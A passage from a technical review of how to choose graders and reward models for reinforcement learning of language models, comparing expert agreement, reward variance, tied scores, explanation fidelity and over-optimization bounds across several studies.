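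Calibration error was almost useless for predicting PPO results. It measures how well the gap between two scores matches the probability that the higher-scoring response is better. A grader whose gaps are all too large can still put the responses in the right order.

Using five responses per prompt helps partly because it makes the test set larger. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, having more responses per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they instead held the annotators' work fixed, measured in pairwise comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped somewhat for best-of-n selection, but not significantly for PPO.

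Which result applies depends on how the expert works. An expert who scores every story out of 100 grades each story once, however the stories are spread over topics, so the relevant comparison is the one with a fixed number of responses. That comparison supports collecting more than two stories per topic, as Ye and Benton do with sixteen, but using only a few topics would make the estimate noisier.

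The quality of the responses made more difference than which model had written them. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own responses gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models. But for best-of-n selection, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the four.

### Selection is easier to predict than training

For best-of-n selection, there is a simple reason why agreement should predict the result. Assume that the expert's and the proxy's scores for responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution together, with correlation r. The highest of n proxy scores then lies some number e of standard deviations above the average. The expert's score for the same response lies on average only r × e standard deviations above its own average, because the proxy's favourite is partly a lucky error. An expert choosing for itself would gain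 e. The share of the possible improvement is therefore

(r × e) / e = r

For sixteen stories, e is about 1.77. If the expert's scores for stories on one topic have a standard deviation of 8 points, the expert's choice is 14 points better than a random story. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 picks a story that is 8.5 points better, or 60 percent of that improvement. In Landesberg's results, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 within prompts and achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement, reasonably close to the 27 percent this rule predicts.

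No such formula holds for reinforcement learning, because r changes as the policy changes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) show how large the difference can be. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model is correct if it gives the good response the highest score. They tested 113 reward models and then had each one choose among sixteen responses to questions on seven other tasks, including mathematics and programming. The models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks.

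Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 over nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6, 22 and 42 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 66 and 67 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
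| Different lineage | 3 | 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Very bad reward models trained bad policies, but above a score of about 50, better reward models did not produce visibly better policies. More surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, yet the policies trained against them barely improved. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The two are closely related, since both descend from the same Llama base model.

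It is not clear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they started from, but they did not show that this causes the problem. They advise developers to apply the top-ranked reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model. Ye and Benton's graders avoid the problem because each grader is the same model as the starting policy. A developer who compares the same rubric on a Qwen grader and a Llama grader faces the problem, and the agreement scores might not reveal it.

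Agreement also means something different in this study. The benchmark's labels come from checks, human annotators and language models, whereas the final results are scores on separate tasks. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same expert provides the scores for choosing a grader and for evaluating the trained policy. It is easier to predict an expert's scores for the trained policy from a grader's agreement with that expert than from its accuracy on labels from other sources.

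### When the most accurate reward model loses

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report what looks like the opposite of Ye and Benton's result. They used PPO to train three language models from the older T5 family to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. For each of three qualities (relevance, factuality and completeness), they compared reward models that differed in accuracy because they had trained for different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance and from 64 to 77 percent for factuality. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

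Chen and colleagues suspect that training against very accurate reward models leads to overfitting. The result may also come from how they evaluated the policies. They used three more reward models as judges, and these were hardly more accurate than the best candidates. The relevance judge was 69.6 percent accurate and the factuality judge 77.8 percent. A candidate's accuracy is its agreement with the labels in the dataset, while its training result depends on a judge that often disagrees with those labels.

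A candidate's accuracy can differ widely from its agreement with the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. A candidate that is equally accurate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, agrees with the judge on only 58 percent of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Another candidate is right on only 65 percent, but it makes all of the judge's mistakes and is wrong on another 5 percent of questions, so it agrees with the judge on 95 percent. We expect the second candidate, though less accurate, to train a policy that the judge rates higher.

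Chance could also explain part of the result more simply. Many reward models are moderately accurate but only one can be the most accurate, so if training results are noisy, the best policy will usually come from a moderately accurate one. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy also gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which can help training with methods other than GRPO.

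The experiment doesn't contradict the rule of choosing the better-matched grader, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure each candidate's agreement with the model that later judged the policies. Their result is still a useful warning for a developer who picks a grader by its accuracy on public preference data and then asks a novelist to judge the stories.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used two standards that were much more alike. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wants from an answer. For every question, a language model wrote one response that follows the list and one that ignores it, and human annotators checked that both were good answers in general. The researchers used six reward models to train a small Qwen model with PPO, and a larger Qwen model graded the resulting policies' answers against the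 same lists.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |
| No training | | 0.136 |

All figures are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas. Spearman's correlation between the two columns is 0.37. For the same six policies, the correlation was only 0.03 and 0.14 on two older benchmarks for personal preferences, which use questions from other sources. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

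Six reward models are too few to support this. Shuffling the six at random would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. The result also depends heavily on one reward model, the smallest InternLM2, which was by far the least accurate but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation would be 0.90. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only the measurement of accuracy, not how much the policies would differ if the researchers repeated the PPO runs.

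The six models also differ in family and size, so a developer can't tell why training with the smallest InternLM2 worked so well. Its scores may have happened to reward something that the judge also rated highly, or the result may have been luck. By contrast, two reward models with 66 to 67 percent accuracy left the policy worse than before training.

### Prompted graders

Few experiments compare prompted graders by both agreement and training results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical questions. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each question, and the grader used it to rate each answer from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained policies against graders that rated answers without a rubric.

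They tested the graders' accuracy on 4,203 health questions, each with an answer approved by clinicians and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. The rubrics raised accuracy at every size of grader, and the small graders gained the most. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies against four graders, with these results:

| Grader | With rubrics | Without rubrics |
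|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.262 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.267 | 0.220 |

Each row compares the same grading model with and without rubrics. All four models trained a better policy with rubrics, although the difference is negligible for the 14B model. This is consistent with graders being more accurate when they have rubrics. Each column compares different grading models with the same type of prompt. Without rubrics, the smallest grader trained the weakest policy, but with rubrics it trained a better policy than two larger graders did. A grader's size is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well it judges with the prompt it will use.

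Gunjal and colleagues made a comparison that is closer to choosing among rubrics. They had rubrics written with and without access to a reference answer. Graders were most accurate with the rubrics based on a reference answer, less accurate with the other rubrics and least accurate with no rubric. Policies trained in these three ways scored 0.359, 0.320 and 0.239 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote criteria for. The scores follow the same order as the graders' accuracy, as Ye and Benton's rule would predict, but three results are too few to rule out chance. The prompts also differed in how much information they gave the grader about the correct answer, so this is more like comparing a rubric from expert critiques with a plain prompt than comparing twenty rubrics from the same critiques.

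The accuracy test in this study was probably easier than grading during training. A damaged answer may contain an obvious medical error, whereas two answers from the same policy may both be correct and differ only in completeness. A grader could therefore do very well on the damaged answers and still be unreliable on the policy's own answers.

*CogEvol*, the project on learning environments described earlier, chose its judge prompts by their agreement with human ratings, as Ye and Benton recommend. This shows that the method is practical with a small team. Showing that it also leads to better policies would require training against the rejected prompts too, and using ratings that compare pages made for the same request.

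### Small differences in agreement

Among graders of the same kind, agreement usually varies much less than it does in a benchmark of 113 reward models. This alone weakens its correlation with training results. Everything else that affects a run, from the random seed to the details of a rubric, still varies as much as before. If r is the correlation over a wide range of graders, and the standard deviation of agreement shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, the correlation becomes

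k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 for PPO. The formula lowers this to 0.38 if the spread of agreement is halved and to 0.20 if it is quartered. The formula assumes that a given difference in agreement has the same effect everywhere in the range.

The results of Malik and colleagues suggest that even this may be too optimistic. Across the twelve reward models in the first two rows of their table, which share the policy's lineage and had seen similar prompts, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is 0.88. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is −0.26. The remaining nine produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other, so the negative sign probably means nothing, but the reward models with higher benchmark scores showed no sign of an advantage.

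Some of this flatness may come from how Malik and colleagues reported their results. They took the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline and therefore any advantage of a reward model that keeps working for longer. They also penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, which makes over-optimization less likely. Ye and Benton's rubrics recovered at most about a third of the possible gain, so there was more room for one rubric to be better than another.

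Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in best-of-n selection. They trained one set of reward models on the same data from starting models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another set on increasingly large portions of the data. Accuracy predicted the results much less well in the second set. They suggest that those reward models may have been too similar.

A correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models shows that agreement can separate good graders from bad ones, but not that it can separate a rubric with 0.52 agreement from one with 0.55. The flipped-label experiment is better evidence for choosing among similar graders because it held the model and training procedure fixed. The nine reward models from the benchmark study are also relevant, although they differed in training data and settings. Together, these results suggest that a developer should use the rubric that agrees better with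 experts if expert scores are already available, but should not expect an advantage of a few hundredths to improve training results much.

Graders with different models or training methods usually vary more in agreement, but they also vary more in other ways. The reward models from the Llama lineage scored up to 23 points higher on the benchmark than the weakest of the nine from the policy's own lineage, yet the policies trained against them ended about 4 to 6 points lower. No adjustment for measurement error would have predicted this. A developer choosing between such graders would learn more from a short training run against each, with the expert scoring a few hundred of the resulting responses, than from estimating their agreement more precisely.

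## What can two equally well-matched graders differ in?

Suppose two of the twenty rubrics both have an advantage correlation of 0.55. Training against one may still work much better than training against the other, because graders can disagree with the expert in different ways and still have the same correlation. They may differ in how widely they spread their scores, how often they give two responses the same score, what they base their judgements on, and whether they make their errors on the best responses or the worst. A developer can check each of these before training, mostly with expert scores that are already available.

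### How widely the scores spread

A grader can rank every response correctly and still give them all nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures how far apart the scores are by reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for its prompt, over the responses that the policy is likely to write. For the four stories with scores of 53, 55, 61 and 71, the variance is 49. If a grader put each score only a tenth as far from the mean of 60, the variance would fall to 0.49 but the order would stay the same.

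The paper's main theorem sets a minimum on training time. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts before training, the time until the average reward has risen by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3)

Cutting V to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies the minimum by ten. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, however accurate the grader is. How much each response contributes to the gradient depends on how far its reward is from the mean, so the gradient is tiny when all the rewards are close together. The proof shows that the higher derivatives also shrink with the variance, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training is under way.

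Another theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one is faster. The accurate model gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model misranks most responses but gives a single excellent one a far higher reward than the rest. Training time with the inaccurate model is inversely proportional to the probability that the policy writes that response. This probability is vanishingly small for a 1,000-word story, so the theorem is more useful as proof that accuracy alone doesn't determine training speed than as a guide to real training runs.

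The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, and a strong reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing how it ranked responses. All the rewards were on the same scale.

| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
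|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training against the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the true reward, but in longer runs the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the six proxies, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

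The negative correlation is probably due in large part to the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The other five proxies rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's responses, so choosing among them by agreement would also have selected the one with the highest variance. High variance isn't enough by itself either. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

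These runs used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO. Both compare each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, but only GRPO divides by the spread of those scores. Under GRPO, the compressed scores of 59.3, 59.5, 60.1 and 61.1 therefore produce the same advantages as the original 53, 55, 61 and 71. The slow start in the theorem should then largely disappear, as long as the small differences are real.

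Dividing compressed scores by their spread may amplify mostly noise. If each grading adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the original scores have a correlation of 0.96 with their noise-free values, but the compressed scores have a correlation of only 0.33. The paper gives a similar warning about multiplying all rewards by a constant, although doing so did not change the trends in preliminary tests. It also includes some GRPO runs and maintains that the theory's implications carry over, but the main comparison with the compressed reward used RLOO.

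For a developer who uses GRPO, the advantage correlation already reflects most of the harm from a narrow spread, because noise lowers the correlation. But it doesn't show how much of a grader's disagreement with the expert would go away with more gradings. Suppose two rubrics both have a correlation of 0.50 from single gradings, but noise has lowered the first rubric's correlation by 5 percent and the second's by 30 percent. Averaging six gradings per story would raise the first rubric's correlation to only 0.52, but the second's to 0.66. The developer can check for this difference without using any expert time, by having each candidate grade a hundred or so stories several times and comparing the variation between stories on the same topic with the variation between gradings of the same story.

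### Tied scores

GRPO can magnify a small difference between two scores, but it can't separate responses with the same score. Ties are common when a grader marks each criterion in a rubric as true or false and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight responses, of which six earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs tie.

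In GRPO, the six tied responses each get an advantage of +0.47, and the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The update pushes hard away from the worst response and equally towards the six at the top, even if the expert finds one of them brilliant and another dull.

Ties lower the advantage correlation, but the reported figure may not reflect them. When a grader gives every response to a prompt the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the developer has to decide whether to skip the prompt or count it as zero. If a grader has a correlation of 0.6 on half the prompts and gives uniform scores on the rest, skipping the uniform prompts yields an average of 0.6, while counting them as zero yields 0.3. The lower figure is more informative, because the policy learns nothing from prompts whose responses all get the same score.

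Uniform groups are also more common in training if training groups are smaller than validation groups. A yes-or-no grader that approves 80 percent of the responses to a prompt gives all sixteen validation responses the same verdict about 3 percent of the time. With groups of eight, as in Ye and Benton's story runs, this happens 17 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores help. They used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with a judge of either 3 or 20 billion parameters. The judge gave each criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Each setting had two test sets, and the policies trained with ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

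Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but tossing a coin would give at least 10 about 23 percent of the time, so the overall result is weak. They did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the larger judge, but only three of the eight with the smaller one.

Going by accuracy, we would have expected the opposite. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. With ratings, the larger judge became less accurate in all four settings, but it usually trained better policies. The smaller judge became more accurate in three of the four, but it usually didn't train better policies.

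The way accuracy was measured may explain part of this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy for each criterion separately, whereas GRPO depends on differences in total reward between responses to one prompt. Suppose a rubric has five equally important criteria, and all eight responses meet four of them while half meet the fifth. A judge that gets the first four right and guesses the fifth is 90 percent accurate, but its rewards differ only where it guesses, so its advantage correlation averages zero. The two formats were also scored differently. A true/false verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of the stronger models, while a rating lost credit for every point of distance from their average. Advantage correlation might therefore have favoured ratings where accuracy did not. This is an inference, and testing it would require scoring whole responses.

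Asking the judge about all criteria in one request also affects ties. The 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the list. In the worst case, tied pairs rose from 26 to 64 percent and uniform groups from 3 to 34 percent. The policy's scores on the two test sets fell only from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494, which is surprisingly little given that a third of the groups provided no training signal. The larger judge was affected much less.

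Fewer ties don't always mean better training either. The small judge tied more pairs in all four settings when it gave its verdict before its critique rather than after. Yet the policies trained with this verdict-first format scored best or joint best in all eight comparisons with the other formats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, errors in the critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

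Ye and Benton's graders score out of 100 and average several gradings, so exact ties should be rare and near-ties are the greater worry. If seven of eight stories score 80 and the eighth scores 80.1, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 100.

Before choosing between two checklist graders, a developer should count the tied pairs and uniform groups each produces, using groups of the size planned for training. The correlation should include uniform groups as zeros. If both graders produce many ties, the developer can easily try asking for ratings and then measure agreement again.

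### The reasons behind a verdict

A grader can pick the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone writes that they froze during a presentation. One reply is comforting and gives its advice as a bulleted list. The other lectures about the amygdala. A grader that prefers the comforting reply for its bullet points agrees with a person who prefers it for its empathy. Training can separate the two features, because the policy can add bullet points to any reply without making it more empathetic.

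Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with an unsound explanation spurious correctness, and measure it as a share of all correct verdicts. They compared two graders that explain their reasoning before choosing between two responses, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of preferences:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
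|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against each grader. A response earned +1 if the grader preferred it to a reference answer from another model and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average test score collapsed under RRM-32B but kept rising under Qwen3-14B, where large gains on general tasks outweighed smaller losses in mathematics, science and programming.

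The fidelity score combines both requirements. It is the share of all pairs for which the grader gives the right verdict and the right reason:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 0.741 × 0.60 = 44.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.41 = 30.6 percent for RRM-32B. Across the graders in the study, the average result of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.366 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with fidelity. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

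These correlations appear to rest on only seven graders, RRM-32B and six others for which Lai and colleagues list final results. Among those six, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of fidelity's advantage comes from the one failed run with RRM-32B. RRM-32B also differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, so its poor reasons may not be the only cause of the collapse.

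Four of the six allow a better-controlled comparison. Lai and colleagues trained graders of 8 and 14 billion parameters in two ways, rewarding either any correct verdict or only correct verdicts with sound reasons, and kept the starting models and other settings the same.

| Grader | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
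| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy averaged 53.9 before training. At both sizes, the grader with sounder reasons improved the policy by about two points more, though it was less than a point more accurate. Rewarding only verdicts made the 14-billion-parameter grader more accurate, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0 percent in the untrained Qwen3-14B to 46.9 percent. Optimizing a grader for agreement therefore risks making its reasons worse.

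Fidelity depends on what counts as the right reason for a verdict. In this study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from several human reviewers, but for the other two benchmarks it had only the correct verdict to justify. It also judged whether a grader's explanation covered the decisive points. On 53 explanations that people also checked, its judgements matched theirs well, with an F1 score of 0.90. But there can be more than one good reason for a verdict, and this may happen often with short stories.

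It is also unclear how much a written explanation reveals about what produced the verdict. The small judge in Zhang and colleagues' study trained its best policies when it wrote the explanation after the verdict, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. A sound explanation from such a grader is weaker evidence that its judgement is sound.

Ye and Benton's expert already writes a critique of every validation response, so a developer can check reasons without asking the expert for more. The developer picks a hundred pairs of stories that the grader and the expert rank the same way, and a strong model checks whether the grader's explanation names the strength or flaw that was decisive in the expert's critiques. If two graders differed as much as Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B did on HelpSteer3, where 41% and 60% of their explanations were good, the gap would be nearly three standard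 errors. Rubrics from the same recipe may differ less, but a developer who reads a few dozen explanations may still notice that one rubric keeps rewarding length or ornate prose.

### Errors among the best responses

Two graders can make equally many mistakes on different parts of the scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why mistakes among the best responses do the most damage. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied ties.)

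Their analysis starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best attainable policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), before rescaling, where r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further. Rewards are percentiles among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If q(u) is the true percentile of a response that the proxy places at percentile u, the trained policy's expected quality is

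∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to the responses that the proxy ranks highest. With β = 1, the top tenth carries 15 percent of the weight. With β = 0.1, it carries 63 percent.

Consider one grader that reverses the order of the best 40 percent of responses and another that reverses the worst 40 percent. Each ranks everything else correctly. Both have a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the expert and rank 84 percent of pairs correctly, so neither measure can tell them apart. The formula gives these values for expected quality, starting from 0.50 before training:

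| β | Perfect grader | Best 40% reversed | Worst 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

While the policy stays close to its starting point, the location of the errors makes no difference. As the policy moves further, the grader that misjudges the worst responses becomes as good as a perfect one. The grader that misjudges the best responses produces over-optimization, with quality rising to about 0.7 and then falling towards 0.6.

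The theorem assumes that two responses of equal quality always get the same proxy score. A grader that gives ornate prose higher scores breaks this assumption, and it can rate a bad ornate story above a good plain one. A real grader's errors among mediocre responses can therefore do more harm than the table indicates if they lift a bad response to the top of the grader's ranking.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then refine it by adding criteria that distinguish two responses. The responses came from either a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a medical example, two answers both earned 18 of 20 points under the initial rubric. The refined rubric gave credit for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

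The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO against the different rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The researchers also measured how often the rubrics picked the same response as GPT-4.1, both on pairs of responses from the stronger model and on pairs from the untrained policy.

| Rubrics | Accuracy, stronger model's responses | Accuracy, untrained policy's responses | Win rate on medical questions after training |
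|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one better pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four better pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four better, more varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The second and third rows come closest to a choice between equally matched graders. A developer who tested these rubrics on the untrained policy's responses would have slightly preferred those refined with one good pair, but those refined with one better pair were more accurate on the stronger model's responses and trained the better policy. They also trained the better policy for finance and general questions, though the difference on one general test set was only 0.3 points. In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair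 peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined much later.

Accuracy at the top of the scale may not be the whole explanation. Ties counted as errors, and the initial rubrics were less than 50 percent accurate on the stronger model's responses, so some of the improvement probably came from breaking ties. Seeing excellent medical answers also gives a rubric writer facts to ask for, much as reference answers helped the rubric writers in Gunjal and colleagues' study. The last row has lower accuracy on the stronger model's responses than the row above it but a higher win rate, although a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could be chance.

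The developer can run a simple check on the existing validation set. For each of the 50 topics, the developer finds the story that a grader scores highest of the sixteen and looks up the expert's score for it, then averages these expert scores. If two graders have the same correlation, the one with the higher average is the safer choice.

Sixteen stories from an untrained policy may include none as good as those it will write later. A stronger model's stories would include higher-scoring ones, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses and low accuracy on the policy's own were poor teachers. Once only two graders remain, the developer can instead have the policy write 64 new stories on each of 50 topics and take the story each grader scores highest on each topic. The expert then scores at most 100 stories. If the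 expert's scores for stories on one topic have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average difference in expert score between the two graders' picks has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

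## Why does agreement fall during training, and what can be done?

A developer measures agreement on responses that the policy wrote before training. After a few hundred steps the policy writes differently, and a rubric that judged the old stories well may misjudge the new ones. Ye and Benton found that the advantage correlation falls during training. It also tends to fall faster for graders that are easier to over-optimize.

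### What training does to agreement

Part of the fall in agreement happens because training improves the stories. Suppose the expert's and the grader's scores for stories on one topic each have a variance of 60. Of that, 36 comes from coherence, which they score alike, and 24 comes from preferences they don't share. Their correlation is 36/60, or 0.60. Training then makes nearly every story coherent, which cuts the shared variance to 6. The correlation drops to 6/30, or 0.20, although the stories are better and the grader hasn't changed. Most of the remaining variation in the grader's scores comes from its own preferences, and if training continues, the policy will drift towards them.

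The policy may also start to write things that the grader was never good at judging. Gao and colleagues, who were the first to carefully measure the rise and fall of the gold reward, expect this shift to be the main cause of the fall. In their example, longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In their analysis, random error unrelated to quality makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never makes it fall.

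Proxy reward scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, as they did in the later rounds of Ye and Benton's rubric runs. When almost every story gets close to full marks, the remaining differences are small, and GRPO magnifies whatever noise they contain.

### How much a starting correlation guarantees

The first-order argument for training against a proxy covers only a very small step. For larger changes, one can work out the worst result that a given correlation allows. Take a single prompt, and let E and P be the expert's and the proxy's scores, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the old policy's responses. If their correlation is r, the expert's score splits into two parts:

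E = r P + √(1 − r²) U

U is the part of the expert's judgement that the proxy misses, rescaled in the same way. Over the old policy's responses, U and P are uncorrelated. The equation holds for every single response, so it also holds on average over the new policy's responses:

expert gain = r × (proxy gain) + √(1 − r²) × (average U under the new policy)

The gains are changes in average score, in standard deviations. Nothing in the proxy reward keeps U from falling. However, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to D, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

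D² = Σ (π_new − π_old)² / π_old

The result is a worst-case bound:

expert gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × D

By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed D. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most (r − √(1 − r²)) × D, which is positive only if r exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. This bound guarantees no gain for a rubric with a correlation of 0.6.

The bound is too pessimistic because it assumes that the policy can use all of D to raise the proxy reward and all of it again to lower U. Suppose instead that the change is linear in the proxy reward, so that training multiplies each response's probability by 1 + cP, where c is a small constant. The average of U then stays at zero because U and P are uncorrelated, and the expert gain is r × c, so a linear change helps at any positive correlation. Such a change is possible only while 1 + cP is not negative for any response, which keeps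 c small.

In general, a proxy gain of G leaves only √(D² − G²) for lowering U. This gives a sharper bound:

expert gain ≥ r G − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − G²)

*Correlated Proxies* derives a different one by splitting the proxy's score instead of the expert's:

expert gain ≥ (G − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

With r = 0.6 and D = 1, the three bounds guarantee these expert gains:

| Proxy gain G | Simple bound | Bound in *Correlated Proxies* | Sharper bound |
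|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (linear change) | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| 0.9 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.39 |

The last two columns turn positive at the same point, where G exceeds √(1 − r²) × D. So the 0.71 threshold is a weakness of the simple bound, not a property of graders. At r = 0.6, the guarantee holds if the proxy gain is more than 80 percent of the largest gain that a change of that size could produce.

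Training falls below that level quite early. Suppose the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution and training multiplies each probability by e^(aP), then rescales. The proxy gain is then a, and D² is e^(a²) − 1. The guarantee ends when the proxy reward has risen by about 0.6 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.4, about 0.9 if it is 0.6, and about 1.3 if it is 0.8. A real run also changes features that don't affect the proxy reward, which increases D and ends the guarantee sooner.

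The bound is useless over a whole training run. D² is at least e^K − 1, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the earlier example from Gao and colleagues' fitted curve, the gold reward peaked at K = 7.4, so D would be at least 40. With r = 0.6, the proxy reward would have to rise by 32 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The bound is informative only while the policy stays close to the one whose responses the expert scored, which is a good reason to measure agreement again as the policy changes.

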